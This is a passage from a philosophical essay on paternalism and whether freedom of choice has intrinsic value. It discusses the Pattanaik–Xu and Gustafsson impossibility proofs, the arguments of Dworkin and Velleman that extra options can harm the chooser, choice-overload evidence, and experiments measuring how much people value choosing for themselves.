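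Van Oosterum would drop exclusion and weigh the reasons directly. Some facts, which he calls modifiers, make a reason stronger or weaker without being reasons themselves. Heavy traffic, for example, weakens one's reason to drive out for fried chicken, though it isn't a reason against having it. In Tom's case, the amount of life at stake strengthens the reason to interfere, and the reason to hold back is weaker because the choice doesn't seem very significant even to Tom. In Ana's case, the importance of a career strengthens the reason to leave her alone.

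He suggests that closeness might also be a modifier, giving friends a stronger reason to interfere than strangers have. This would help Ana's adviser, but it is controversial. Bengtson and Midtgaard argue in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships* that paternalism is no less wrong when a friend knows the person better or has a special duty to help.

The weighing view handles Tom more easily, but it has no formula for drawing lines either. Van Oosterum doesn't say how much future happiness outweighs how important a choice, so his charge of arbitrariness applies to some extent to his own view. The view also has an awkward implication for interference that turns out well. On his account, the wrong consists in acting on a reason about someone's well-being when a stronger reason to hold back defeats it. Suppose the call saves Ana from ten years of debt, and this is enough to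 outweigh the reason to hold back. Then the adviser hasn't wronged her and has nothing to apologise for. But if I rightly break a promise to a friend, I still owe the friend an explanation. It seems at least as clear that the adviser owes Ana one, and shouldn't let her go on believing that the landlord changed his mind. An authority that others may sometimes override explains this obligation better than a reason that has been outweighed.

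Small interferences cause the opposite problem. Feinberg insisted that no interference with personal sovereignty is trivial, just as a patrol that strays ten metres over a border has still crossed it. De Marneffe thinks that a person can keep the status of an independent adult under a seat belt law. Defenders of authority can agree with him without giving up their view, if they allow that some violations of the right matter very little. But they can't easily say that a seat belt law doesn't violate the right, at least when its only purpose is to protect the person wearing the belt.

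The authority view also needs a line between people who have this authority over a decision and people who don't. Feinberg draws it where a choice is voluntary enough, and Arneson objects that this makes a very small difference in voluntariness matter enormously. If Ana decides after a sleepless week, her choice might fall just below the line, when one good night's sleep might have put it just above. Defenders can reply that there has to be a line because people need to know who decides before they argue about what would be best. This is a good reason to have a rule, but it is harder to believe that an extra hour of sleep completely changes Ana's moral standing against the adviser.

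## Proofs about whether freedom of choice can have value of its own

Defenders of the intrinsic view, unlike defenders of the authority view, have to show that having options is good for Ana. If choosing is good in itself, some option sets should be better to choose from than others. Economists and philosophers have tested this idea with proofs. They write down conditions, or axioms, that any sensible ranking of option sets should meet, and work out which rankings meet them all. Sometimes no ranking does, and sometimes the only one that does is one hardly anyone wants.

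### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank option sets by how much freedom of choice they offer. Let A ≽ B mean that set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B, A ≻ B that it offers more, and A ~ B that they offer the same amount. The three axioms are:

1. Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y}. A person with only one option has no freedom of choice, whatever the option is.
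2. Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two different options offer more freedom of choice than one of them alone.
3. Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

The ranking must also be transitive, meaning that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. Although each axiom looks harmless, together they imply that a set with more options always offers more freedom, and that sets of the same size always offer equal freedom.

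The proof starts from the first axiom, which implies that {red car} ~ {train}. Adding a blue car to both sets doesn't change the comparison, so {blue car, red car} ~ {blue car, train}. The same reasoning shows that any two pairs with an option in common tie. Pairs with nothing in common also tie, because each ties with a third pair that takes one option from each of them. Similar steps show that all sets of three tie, and so on. The second axiom implies that {blue car, train} ≻ {train}, and adding a bicycle to both sets gives {blue car, train, bicycle} ≻ {train, bicycle}. In the same way, one more option always adds freedom, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

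Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle "naive". In their example of the cars and the train, most people think the train adds more freedom than a second car does. Garnett's *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* (2015) describes an imaginary state that allows only heterosexual marriage but prints the licences in many fonts and layouts. Its citizens have many marriage options, but with hardly any variety among them.

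Most writers have therefore concluded that something is wrong with the axioms, and independence is the obvious one to doubt. Adding the option of a blue car increases freedom a lot when the only other option is a train, and very little when it is a red car, but the axiom treats the two additions alike. According to Cote's *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (2021), Pattanaik and Xu found the result absurd and came to reject the conditions that led to it. In later work, they proposed that an extra option adds nothing if every reasonable person would rank it below something already available.

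It is difficult to measure freedom of choice by the variety of options instead of their number. Under one natural rule, the better of two additions to a set is the one that differs more from the existing option it most resembles. Cote reports Martin van Hees's proof that no transitive ranking can follow this rule once there are four or more possible options. Garnett would still give some weight to the number of options, because he thinks this is the best way for a state to stay neutral between its citizens' values.

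These results concern how much freedom of choice people have, so they don't show whether that freedom is valuable. Someone could agree that a tenth car adds a little freedom but deny that the added freedom is worth anything.

### Gustafsson's theorem

Gustafsson ranks option sets by the intrinsic value of the freedom of choice they offer, and argues that no such ranking can be right. His example is a person who might buy insurance, skip it, or get the same insurance free. A rational person may prefer buying to skipping, because it reduces risk, or skipping to buying, because it saves money now. But any rational person must prefer free insurance to both. If freedom of choice has intrinsic value, Gustafsson argues, five conditions should hold:

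1. Value of Rational Diversity: if a rational person may prefer x to y and may also prefer y to x, then {x, y} offers better freedom of choice than {x}.
2. Insignificance of Dominated Options: adding options to a set doesn't improve the freedom of choice it offers if the set already contains something that any rational person must prefer to all the additions.
3. Harmlessness of Expansions: adding options to a set never makes the freedom of choice it offers worse.
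4. Parity of No-Choice Situations: if two sets have only one option each, neither offers better freedom of choice than the other.
5. Transitivity: if X offers at least as good freedom of choice as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X offers at least as good freedom of choice as Z.

Gustafsson supports the second condition with an example from Sen. Suppose a buyer can already get a certain car, and then becomes able to get a similar one with a defective gearbox as well. She could reasonably say that her opportunities are neither better nor worse than before.

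The proof also requires two options that rational people may rank either way and a third that they must prefer to both. The insurance example provides such options, as does Sugden's dental example. Patients may reasonably disagree about whether a painful operation is worse than one with side effects, but all of them should prefer an operation with neither.

In the derivation below, "better" and "as good" refer only to the intrinsic value of the freedom of choice a set offers.

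| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {free} | Harmlessness |
| 2 | {buy, skip, free} is not better than {free} | Insignificance |
| 3 | {free} is exactly as good as {buy, skip, free} | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | {buy, skip, free} is at least as good as {buy, skip} | Harmlessness |
| 5 | {buy, skip} is better than {buy} | Rational Diversity |
| 6 | {free} is better than {buy} | Steps 3, 4 and 5, with Transitivity |
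| 7 | {free} is not better than {buy} | Parity |

Steps 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the conditions is false.

The same argument applies to Ana if she gets a third offer that every sensible person would rank above both the insurance job and the bakery. She then has nothing to weigh up, so choosing among the three seems no better, as a choice, than being given the third job with no alternative, which involves no choice. But she still has her original two options, so her choice should be at least as good as it was before. It seems to follow that her original choice between the insurance job and the bakery had no value as a choice either.

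Gustafsson gives up Rational Diversity, the only condition that implies that some option sets offer better freedom of choice than others. If freedom of choice has no intrinsic value, no set offers better freedom of choice than any other, and the other four conditions hold trivially.

Sugden raised two worries about this way of arguing. The first is that if freedom of choice has no intrinsic value, it is odd to trust our intuitions about what that value would be like. Gustafsson answers that atheists reason the same way when they ask what a wholly good and omnipotent God would do about evil. The second worry is that the argument may prove too much. Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of combining people's rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of attractive conditions, yet few people conclude that democracy has no intrinsic value. Gustafsson is willing to say that democracy is probably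 valuable only as a means, but he also doubts one of Arrow's conditions. The latter answer is more useful because it makes the strength of such arguments depend on how good each condition is.

### The prisoner and the guards

Jones and Sugden had already published a similar theorem in *Evaluating choice* (1982). In their example, guards stop locking a prisoner's cell at night but will shoot anyone who comes out, so the prisoner's option set becomes {stay, get shot}.

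Under one of their principles, adding an option improves freedom of choice whenever a rational person may prefer that option to everything already in the set. Adding "stay" to {get shot} is therefore an improvement. Under another principle, no other addition is an improvement, so {stay, get shot} is no better than {stay}. Together, the principles imply that {stay} offers better freedom of choice than {get shot}, but the two should tie because neither set offers any choice.

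Gustafsson thinks a defender of the intrinsic view can escape this proof by rejecting the first principle. A prisoner who may stay in his cell is better off than one who will certainly be shot, but perhaps only because the outcome is better. Choosing on pain of death is a poor example of valuable freedom. Rational Diversity is a weaker principle because it applies only where rational people could prefer either option. It doesn't apply to the prisoner, since nobody could rationally prefer getting shot. Gustafsson's theorem is therefore harder to avoid.

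Jones and Sugden thought that saying freedom of choice has intrinsic value could mean at least two things, and that people shift between these meanings as they consider one principle after another. They didn't conclude that it lacks intrinsic value. An option set might be valuable because it can satisfy many different reasonable preferences, or because it makes a person take a significant decision. In the insurance example, free insurance satisfies everyone, so {free} is better than {buy} in the first sense, and Parity fails. Harmlessness fails in the second sense, where {buy, skip} is better than {buy, skip, free} because choosing from the larger set requires no serious thought.

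Gustafsson replies that his conditions should hold for the overall value of freedom of choice, whatever goes into it. But if one part of that value conflicts with Parity and another with Harmlessness, it is not obvious why the total should satisfy both. He therefore has to defend each condition separately, which he does.

### Can clearly worse options add value?

Counting options satisfies every condition except Insignificance, so rejecting that condition is enough to remove the contradiction. Hurka would reject it, since he thinks there is value in turning down even bad options. Gustafsson answers with a two-step argument, which Cote illustrates with oranges. Suppose a person has one orange and then gets a choice of three that differ in no way a rational person could care about. This doesn't improve her freedom of choice in any way that matters. Then one of the extra oranges rots and the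 other dries out. She still has three options, but two of them are worse, so this isn't an improvement either. The two steps together have added two clearly worse options to her original orange, so the argument concludes that adding such options doesn't improve her freedom of choice in any way that matters.

In his thesis, Cote rejects both steps of Gustafsson's argument. A person who picks one of three nearly identical oranges is responsible for a tiny difference in how her life goes, and he thinks this responsibility is worth a tiny amount. Once two of the oranges have gone bad, more depends on her choice, so she is responsible for more. He adds that people often choose irrationally, so someone who avoids an obviously bad option can take some credit for it.

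Cote's summary of Gustafsson's argument is slightly inaccurate. Cote says the argument assumes that if freedom has intrinsic value, *every* added option must have intrinsic value too, but Gustafsson assumes only that some choices have it. The error doesn't damage Cote's reply, which needs only one of the five conditions to be false.

Anyone who takes this way out must accept that bad options can add as much value as a serious choice. Suppose Ana's choice between the job and the bakery is worth 10 as a choice. By Harmlessness, the choice is still worth at least 10 when she gets the better third offer. By Parity, being given that third job with no alternative is worth nothing as a choice. Keeping the first two jobs, which no sensible person would now take, must therefore add at least 10. Hurka might accept this, since turning down two careers settles a good deal about a person's life, but it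 is much harder to accept for someone who values choice because it lets people decide between things worth wanting.

Gustafsson also considers the reply that bad options might make a set more varied. He says that only relevant new features count, and free insurance already has both of the good features here, safety and no cost. Skipping insurance adds the risk of an uninsured loss, but bad features like this don't count. If they did, a pay cut would improve a worker's freedom by adding the prospect of poverty.

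### Can a good option make a choice worse?

Someone might instead hold that only options a person could rationally choose count toward freedom of choice. On this view, {buy, skip} contains two such options and {buy, skip, free} only one, so adding free insurance reduces that freedom.

Gustafsson's reply is about what is better overall. Suppose the third job pays Ana one pound a month more than whichever of the other two she prefers and is otherwise just as good for her. If the new offer destroys something of substantial value and gives her an extra pound a month, it leaves her worse off. He thinks a liberal can't plausibly say this, since Ana has lost none of her original options.

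Sugden comes close to saying it about a similar case. He writes that the smaller set requires a person to make a significant decision about her life. He grants that we would all rather not have to, but asks why we should expect developing valuable faculties to be pleasant. Gustafsson points out that this makes the decision a means to better faculties. Sugden's thought would still support the intrinsic view if making significant decisions were good in itself. But then Ana's friends would have a reason to hide the third job from her, which seems a poor way to respect her freedom.

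Too many options might also make it hard to choose well. That is no help against the theorem, which never needs more than three.

### Sen and *Cymbeline*

Sen gives an example that seems to count against Parity. Suppose you decide to read Shakespeare's *Cymbeline* one Sunday, though you could read any book you own. Someone might then order you to read a matinee idol's reminiscences, which you would not have chosen, or order you to read the *Cymbeline* you had already chosen. Sen agrees that both orders reduce your freedom, but he thinks it would be absurd to say they leave you equally unfree. If this is true of freedom of choice, {free} can be better than {buy}, and the last step of the proof fails.

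Gustafsson replies that neither order leaves you any choice, so the two situations can't differ in the value of the choice they offer. He suspects that Sen uses "freedom" more broadly, to include being able to lead the life one would choose. Cote similarly says that a person who obeys an order to do what she wants acts voluntarily but still has no choice.

I think they are right, as Ana's case shows. The adviser's call is easier to bear if she would have taken the insurance job anyway than if she had set her heart on the bakery. But that is because she gets the work she would have chosen, which an instrumentalist already counts in her favour. Sen's example gives no reason to think that choosing adds anything further.

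Carter, Hillel Steiner and Matthew Kramer doubt Parity for a different reason. They think a person's freedom also depends on how many things others prevent her from doing, so two people with one option each could be unequally free. Cote replies with the example of two slaves who have no choice about anything, one of them slightly more able-bodied than the other. In Cote's view, the more able-bodied slave has lost more freedom, but both now have equally little.

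Kramer also argues that there are no single-option sets, because anyone who can do something can also refrain from doing it. Even a person in the path of an unstoppable wall can move or stay passive. Gustafsson avoids this problem by allowing options to include things that merely happen to a person.

### Giving up transitivity, or rational requirements

Transitivity is hard to deny, because comparisons such as "at least as tall as" and "at least as old as" are all transitive. Pattanaik and Xu have suggested that the weight of an option's features might change with a person's values and the norms of her society. The ranking could then fail to be transitive if these changed between comparisons. Gustafsson answers that we can keep the person and the society the same throughout the proof. He also allows that rational people may rank the same options differently, since each person's ranking can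 still be transitive.

Followers of David Hume have another reply to the theorem. They hold that reason never requires anyone to prefer one thing to another, so nobody has to prefer free insurance. Cote calls this the prevailing view in economics and philosophy, and thinks it makes the theorem easy to resist. But on this view Insignificance never applies. Humeans who think that freedom of choice has intrinsic value, and that a car with a defective gearbox adds nothing to it, therefore need some other explanation of why the car adds nothing. Cote can avoid this problem by saying that the car does add something.

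### Values that don't belong to option sets

Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice, if it is valuable, is valuable only as a means. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because it concerns only the intrinsic value of the freedom of choice that an option set offers. Gustafsson explicitly leaves aside other values connected with choice, which include Scanlon's representative value. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, uses Scanlon's work to argue that an extra option gives a person more scope to express herself only if she can compare it with her favourite option, isn't indifferent between the two, and has some concern on which the extra option doesn't rank lower. Whether an extra option gives her more scope therefore depends on her own values.

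Costella agrees with Gustafsson that clearly worse options add nothing. But representative value gives a good reason to think that added options are sometimes harmful. If Ana pays for insurance she can barely afford, this may show how much she worries about her mother, but taking the same insurance shows very little if she can get it free. In the same way, the adviser's promise to cover her losses meant that signing the lease showed very little. Scanlon can easily accept this, because he never claimed that every set of options has representative value or that more options bring more of it.

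Symbolic value depends on what other people are allowed to do as well as on a person's own options. Suppose a country lets men turn down free insurance but makes women take it. No sensible woman would turn it down, so by Insignificance, the law does not reduce the value of her freedom of choice, but it is still an insult to her. If the law applied to everyone, women would have the same options, but the law would no longer treat them as less competent than men.

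Claims of authority are different from rankings of option sets. Ana's only option is the insurance job both after the burst pipe and after the adviser's call, so the two cases have the same place in any ranking of option sets, even though only the adviser wronged her. Gustafsson similarly allows that someone might object to a legal ban on a clearly worse option because the ban itself is bad, without thinking that the option was worth having.

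A defender of the authority view can therefore accept every step of the proof, but still has to answer Gustafsson if they think Ana has the final say because freedom of choice is good in itself. The theorem doesn't undermine her authority if the reason for it is instead that no competent adult is entitled to run another's life.

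## Whether more options are always better for the chooser

Gustafsson's proof assumes that an extra option never makes a person's freedom of choice worse. Whether an extra option can make the *person* worse off is a separate question, and there is a simple argument that it can't. Ana can ignore a new option if she doesn't want it, and she gains if she does. John Rawls relied on this argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he wrote that people don't have to accept more than they want, "nor does a person suffer from greater liberty".

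The best-member rule gives the same answer. If every option in set A is also in set B, then

max u(x) over A ≤ max u(x) over B,

because the best member of A is still there in B. An added option is therefore worth something or nothing, but never less than nothing.

The rule leaves out people who take an option by mistake, as the adviser fears Ana will. More surprisingly, an option can also harm people who never make mistakes, including those who are right to take it.

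### The costs of having to decide

Gerald Dworkin argued that more options are not always better for the chooser in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988, first published in 1982). In *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement*, Annegarn (2014) reviews Dworkin's reasons and applies them to parents who might one day be able to enhance an embryo's genes.

The first reason is that deciding takes time, effort and worry. In the earlier calculation, a week of talking to bakers raised Ana's chance of choosing well from 60 to 65 percent, which gained her 3 points on average. If the sleep she lost that week was worse for her than losing 3 points, she should have decided on Monday. Now suppose the landlord mentions a second shop, which has a one in ten chance of suiting her 20 points better than her best existing option. Even if she would always recognise this after looking into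 it, the second shop would gain her only 2 points on average. If the effort of looking into it is as bad for her as losing 3 points, she gains nothing from the offer.

Dworkin disputes the simple argument that Ana could ignore the second shop and lose nothing. Once people know they have a choice, he argues, others can hold them responsible for not making it. If the first shop fails, Ana's mother can ask why she never looked at the second. Dworkin's own example is amniocentesis, a test on the fluid around a fetus. Parents who decline the test may have to answer for that decision, whereas before such tests existed, nobody could blame parents for failing to find out about a fetus's condition.

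When people are responsible for a choice, others can also pressure them over it. If parents can choose a child's sex, grandparents who want a boy can press them to choose one. Annegarn adds an example from the psychiatrist Peter Kramer. Once a few athletes take steroids, the others are free to refuse, but they must then give up goals they have spent years training for.

Finally, a new option can change the old ones. Dworkin points out that if the law lets people work on the Sabbath, nobody can work six days and still be sure that everyone else will rest on the seventh. Similarly, a couple who marry where divorce is impossible can count on a permanence that couples can't have once divorce is allowed, even couples who never think of divorcing.

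A defender of the simple argument can object that these last cases don't involve larger option sets. Resting while everyone else rests is a different option from resting while others may work, so the law has replaced an option as well as adding one. The objection is fair, and Dworkin himself sets aside cases where the larger set leaves out part of the smaller one. But it protects the argument from these cases by making it much less useful. When someone offers Ana something new, she can't use the argument to decide whether to welcome it until she knows that everything she had before will stay unchanged.

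### Bargaining with fewer options

Having an option can also harm someone because of how other people respond to it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. A seller who knows this may hold out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer may have saved almost $4,000 by making higher prices unacceptable to himself.

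Schelling thought union officials might do something similar. If they want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60, they can stir up their members so much that the officials would lose their positions for accepting less than $2. Management then faces a strike that the officials can no longer prevent.

The tactic works only if the other side knows about it. Even then, the seller might pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. The seller might also have already made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale, though both would have gained from one.

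The buyer does better with fewer prices open to him, but he narrowed them by using another option, the power to bind himself. His case therefore gives him no reason to want someone else to run his affairs. The literature's case of a night cashier in a convenience store is different. Robbers have a reason to threaten a cashier who can open the safe. If one points a gun at him, he is right to open it, and he can still wish he had never been able to. The owner can protect him by keeping the combination from him, and the cashier has no obvious reason to mind that the owner didn't ask.

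### Having to refuse

The cashier suffers because of robbers, but an option can also do harm among friends. Velleman (1992), in *Against the Right to Die*, gives the example of a dinner invitation. Before it arrives, the guest is absent from the host's table by default, as on every other evening. Afterwards, he can go or he can refuse, but he can no longer stay away without refusing. He might rank these outcomes as follows:

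staying away uninvited ≻ going ≻ refusing

If so, he should accept, but he is still worse off than if the host had never asked. Asking him first whether he would like an invitation doesn't help, since that question puts him in the same awkward position.

Velleman uses this to argue against giving patients an institutional right to euthanasia, meaning a rule that obliges caregivers to provide it on request. He assumes that patients never choose wrongly and grants that death is sometimes a benefit to which a person is morally entitled. He worries about patients who would be best off staying alive without having to choose to. Once they have the option of euthanasia, other people will see their survival as their choice and may expect them to justify it. A patient may depend on friends and relatives for most of what still makes life worth living, and these people often bear the cost of her care.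 If she can't give them a reason they accept, she risks losing their regard. She may then reasonably choose euthanasia, even though she would have been better off without the option.

In a later version of *Against the Right to Die*, Velleman compares this to a right to duel in a society obsessed with honour. A man who refuses a duel there looks like a coward, but only if he could have accepted. A ban therefore removes most people's reasons for duelling. Velleman denies that his argument is paternalistic in the objectionable sense, because he wants to protect patients from harm by whoever makes the offer, not from their own mistakes.

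The argument doesn't settle what the law should be, and in 1992 Velleman said he was far from a final judgment. He would consider permitting doctors to provide euthanasia with the patient's consent, without giving patients a right to it. But this leaves the final decision with the doctor, which a defender of the authority view will find hard to accept in a matter so clearly the patient's own. Some patients would also welcome the option, and nobody can reliably offer it only to them. Velleman's reasoning makes it plausible that the option would harm other patients, but doesn't show how many. That depends on how families behave and what patients assume about them.

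Like Bader, Velleman distinguishes promoting choice from respecting it. The fact that some options are harmful counts against trying to give people as many options as possible, but it doesn't show that we may overrule a decision someone has already made.

### Flexibility and temptation

Having more options can be bad for a person because of what she herself will do later, just as it can be because of what other people will do. Economists model this by asking how someone would rank menus in the morning if she had to choose from one of them at lunchtime. David Kreps showed in 1979 how to represent a preference for flexibility, where a person wants a larger menu because she doesn't yet know what she will feel like eating. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) model someone who knows she ought to eat the vegetarian meal and wants a menu without the hamburger so that it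 won't tempt her.

Suppose Ana is equally likely to be in either of two moods. In one, the vegetarian meal is worth 10 to her and the hamburger 4. In the other, the vegetarian meal is worth 4 and the hamburger 8. On average, the vegetarian meal alone is worth 7, the hamburger alone is worth 6, and a menu with both is worth 9, because she can eat whichever suits her mood.

For the tempted diner, Gul and Pesendorfer value a menu A by

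U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. Here u measures how good a meal is by her morning judgment, and v measures how tempting it is at lunch. Let u be 10 for the vegetarian meal and 4 for the hamburger, and let v be 0 and 3. With both on the menu, she chooses the vegetarian meal, since 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 3. But resisting the hamburger costs her 3, so the menu is worth only 7.

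| Menu | Ana knows what she will want | Ana is unsure of her mood | The hamburger tempts Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian meal only | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Hamburger only | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 9 | 7 |

If the hamburger's temptation rose from 3 to 8, Ana would give in, and the menu with both would be worth 4, the same as the hamburger alone. At 3, she chooses correctly but still loses something, so the simple argument fails even for someone with self-control.

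Gul and Pesendorfer's main assumption is that a combined menu is never better than the better of its two parts and never worse than the worse one. They acknowledge that temptations might add up. Someone who can resist either bread or cake may find lunch harder with both in front of her than with either alone. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues, for similar reasons, that the assumption rules out plausible forms of temptation.

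The two models don't conflict, since the same person can want to keep her career options open and also want hamburgers off the menu. Neither model distinguishes between Ana avoiding the hamburger by booking a vegetarian restaurant and her adviser getting it taken off the menu. Her lunch is worth 10 in both cases. Someone who thinks it matters who removed the option needs a reason that isn't in either model.

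### When there is too much to choose from

The best-known evidence that people can have too many options comes from a tasting booth in a Californian grocery shop. In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper displayed either 24 jams or 6. Sixty percent of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display and 40 percent at the smaller one. But only 3 percent of those who stopped at the larger display then bought a jar, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one. For every hundred shoppers who passed, about 2 bought jam from the larger display and 12 from the smaller one.

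The psychologist Barry Schwartz drew much larger conclusions in *The Paradox of Choice*, arguing that the downsides of choosing, such as regret and self-blame, grow with the number of options. He thought this might help explain why depression had risen while happiness had not.

Later reviews make the jam result look less typical. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, discusses two. In 2010, Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 studies and found an average effect of almost zero. More options made things worse in some studies and better in others, and the reviewers couldn't say why. In 2015, Chernev and colleagues proposed four conditions that make overload more likely: the task is difficult, because people are short of time or have to compare many features; the set of options is complex, with none clearly best; people don't already know what they like; and they have to buy something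 and aren't just browsing.

Chernev's review gives good reason to think that overload is real in some settings, even though the average effect across studies is near zero. The review also complicates the intrinsic view, because the choices that seem most worth having may be among the most unpleasant to make. Where a reasonable person could go either way, as Raz requires, no option is clearly best, so choosing is likely to be hard.

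Not buying jam is a poor measure of harm, since many shoppers do fine without it. Schmidt notes that most studies look at one decision and its immediate effects. A person who spends an afternoon finding jeans that fit can buy the same pair for years, and an unpleasant month of comparing careers may benefit someone for decades. Much of the difficulty comes from how sellers arrange the options. Nobody could use a shop with 75 million products in random order, but a search box makes it manageable without removing any of them. Because most of the experiments concern shopping, they are weak evidence about choices such as whom to marry or where to live.

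Having several options also doesn't make choosing satisfying if people can't tell them apart. Botti, Iyengar and McGill (2022), in *Choice freedom*, describe an experiment in which people either chose an option or were given the same one. Choosing made them more satisfied only if they had information showing how the options differed in quality. A patient who picks between two drugs with unfamiliar names may gain very little from choosing.

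### How much choice is enough

Even if extra options are mostly harmless, a society might already have enough of them. According to what Schmidt calls the Sufficiency View, expanding choice is an important goal only up to some level, not far above what well-off people in rich liberal countries now have. The strong form of the view holds that there is reason to reduce choice beyond this level, the medium form that there is no reason to add more, and the weak form that there is at best a very weak reason to add more whenever that means giving up something else.

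Those who deny that more options are always better appeal partly to well-being, citing choice overload, and partly to autonomy. Raz and Michael Blake hold that once people have an adequate range of options, further ones don't make them more autonomous.

Schmidt rejects all three forms. He thinks the earlier arguments, which rest on not knowing what people will want, still hold at high levels of choice, and he adds that people need to explore before they commit. To answer the argument from autonomy, he imagines someone who lives for dancing and wins the lottery. The money makes a life of dancing possible, even though it doesn't make the desire to dance any more the dancer's own. He also points to past mistakes about how much choice is enough. In 1982, when incomes were over 40 percent lower and social norms restricted gay people much more, a northern European might have thought people had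 enough choice, but few people would now agree.

This last argument is weaker than it looks. The Sufficiency View concerns only the non-specific value of more choice. As Schmidt himself says, its defenders can welcome a new treatment for vertigo because it treats vertigo. They can welcome longer lives and the freedom to live openly with a same-sex partner for similar reasons. To refute them, Schmidt needs examples of improvements that are valuable partly because they add to choice, and these are hard to distinguish from improvements that are valuable only for other reasons.

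His way of measuring choice makes this harder. He counts every added option as an increase in choice but gives more weight to valuable options and to those that lead to further options. On this measure, a fiftieth brand of bottled water adds almost no choice and affordable housing adds a great deal. This weighting is sensible, but it makes his conclusion easier to accept by bringing it closer to the claim that people should have better options. Carter made the same complaint about measures of freedom that depend on how good the options are.

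The evidence from whole societies is mixed. Schmidt cites a study of 56 countries by Ronald Inglehart and colleagues, which found that people are happier where they feel they have more free choice and control over their lives. He adds that depression rates outside the United States mostly stayed level before the pandemic, which counts against Schwartz's argument. But feeling in control of one's life isn't the same as having many options, and both tend to occur alongside democracy and tolerance. Botti and colleagues report an analysis of 63 nations in which freedom of choice explained well-being better than wealth did, but was also associated with more depression and stress.

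The strong form of the Sufficiency View therefore has little support, since nothing here shows that rich societies would do better with less choice overall. The weak form is more plausible, because someone can accept all of Schmidt's reasons for valuing choice and still think that a little more choice is rarely worth a serious sacrifice for people who already have a lot of it.

### Some choice and more choice

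Most of these arguments compare having some choice with having more, not with having none. Forbes' *I'm Pro-Choice* (2005) reports an experiment in which people who ate a chocolate picked by the experimenter were much less satisfied than people who had picked their own. Despite his examples, Dworkin thinks that a person's life is her own partly because her choices have shaped it. He can consistently add that a particular extra option would do her no good.

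An option can also be good in one way and bad on balance. If having the option benefits the dinner guest by 5 and the awkwardness of refusing harms him by 20, the invitation leaves him worse off overall, even though he still gets the benefit of 5. Harmful options therefore show that more choice is not always better overall, but they leave open whether choice has some intrinsic value. A defender of the intrinsic view still has to say how much.

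They also don't show that someone else should decide. Schmidt suggests that a person facing hundreds of health plans could ask an expert for a short list of good ones. The person then has fewer plans to compare but has gained an option, since the full list is still available. This won't work where even asking does harm, as with the invitation. In such cases, people sometimes have to withhold an offer without consulting anyone.

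Ana's adviser might claim that the bakery is such a case, because choosing has made her worry for a week and would expose her to blame if she failed. That would have been a reason for the landlord not to mention the shop. But the adviser's call can't return Ana to the position of someone who never had to choose, because by then she has the offer, has lost sleep over it and has probably told her mother about it.

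## What experiments show about people's wish to choose for themselves

Suppose Ana learns of the adviser's plan on Wednesday and offers money to keep making the decision herself. She may value choosing for itself. But if she believes she is right nine times in ten, she may be paying only because she expects to choose better than the adviser. This second reason is stronger for some people than for others, because people differ in what they want and in how far they trust themselves. Asking people in a survey how much they value control doesn't avoid the problem, because control usually gets people things they want. To separate the two reasons, an experimenter has to measure how well people expect to choose and adjust for it, or set up a choice that nobody can make better than anyone else.

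### Allowing for confidence

In a 2014 experiment, Owens and colleagues let people bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. To earn the most by their own estimates, people should have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) reports that they did so 64.9 percent of the time, giving up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings. Some of this may be pride, since betting on the partner can feel like admitting that the partner knows more.

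In the same year, Bartling, Fehr and Herz studied people who could keep a decision about a joint project or hand it to a subordinate. They found the point at which each person considered the two options equally good, then had the person value the two resulting gambles outside the game. If the person valued the gamble that came with keeping control less than the other, the difference measured what control was worth to them. The researchers concluded that decision rights have a value beyond their usefulness, but the decision also affected the subordinate's earnings, so some people may have wanted power over somebody else.

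Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested a case much closer to Ana's. Fifty people repeatedly picked one of two shapes, and the right shape earned £10. The experimenters told them to look for rules that made some shapes better, "if any". There were none, so everyone was right about half the time. The experimenters then let them hand decisions over to computer algorithms, and showed them each algorithm's success rate and fee before every decision. To earn the most, people needed to hand over half of the decisions, but they handed over fewer than 30 percent. They kept the choice in 47 percent of the cases where the algorithm would have earned them more, and gave it up in 5 percent of the cases where they would have done better themselves.

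On average, people became indifferent between using the adviser and choosing for themselves only when using the adviser was worth £8.15 and choosing for themselves was worth £5. Part of this gap arose because they thought they were right 57 percent of the time. After allowing for that, the premium they put on choosing for themselves was £2.50, a quarter of the difference between a right and a wrong answer. In her decision about the bakery, Ana would give up only 15 percent of the difference between a good and a bad career. When people could only lose money, the premium was £3.53. People also estimated quite accurately how good their decisions about delegating had been, so they seem to have known what they were giving up.

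The adjustment for confidence is rough, though, because people estimated their overall accuracy only once, at the end, but saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. Someone who thought she was right 57 percent of the time overall could still have felt sure about a particular pair and chosen not to delegate it.

### Two lotteries worth the same

In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) avoid this difficulty by offering people a choice between two things they like equally. If neither option is better for a person, she can't get a better outcome by choosing for herself, however highly she rates her own judgment.

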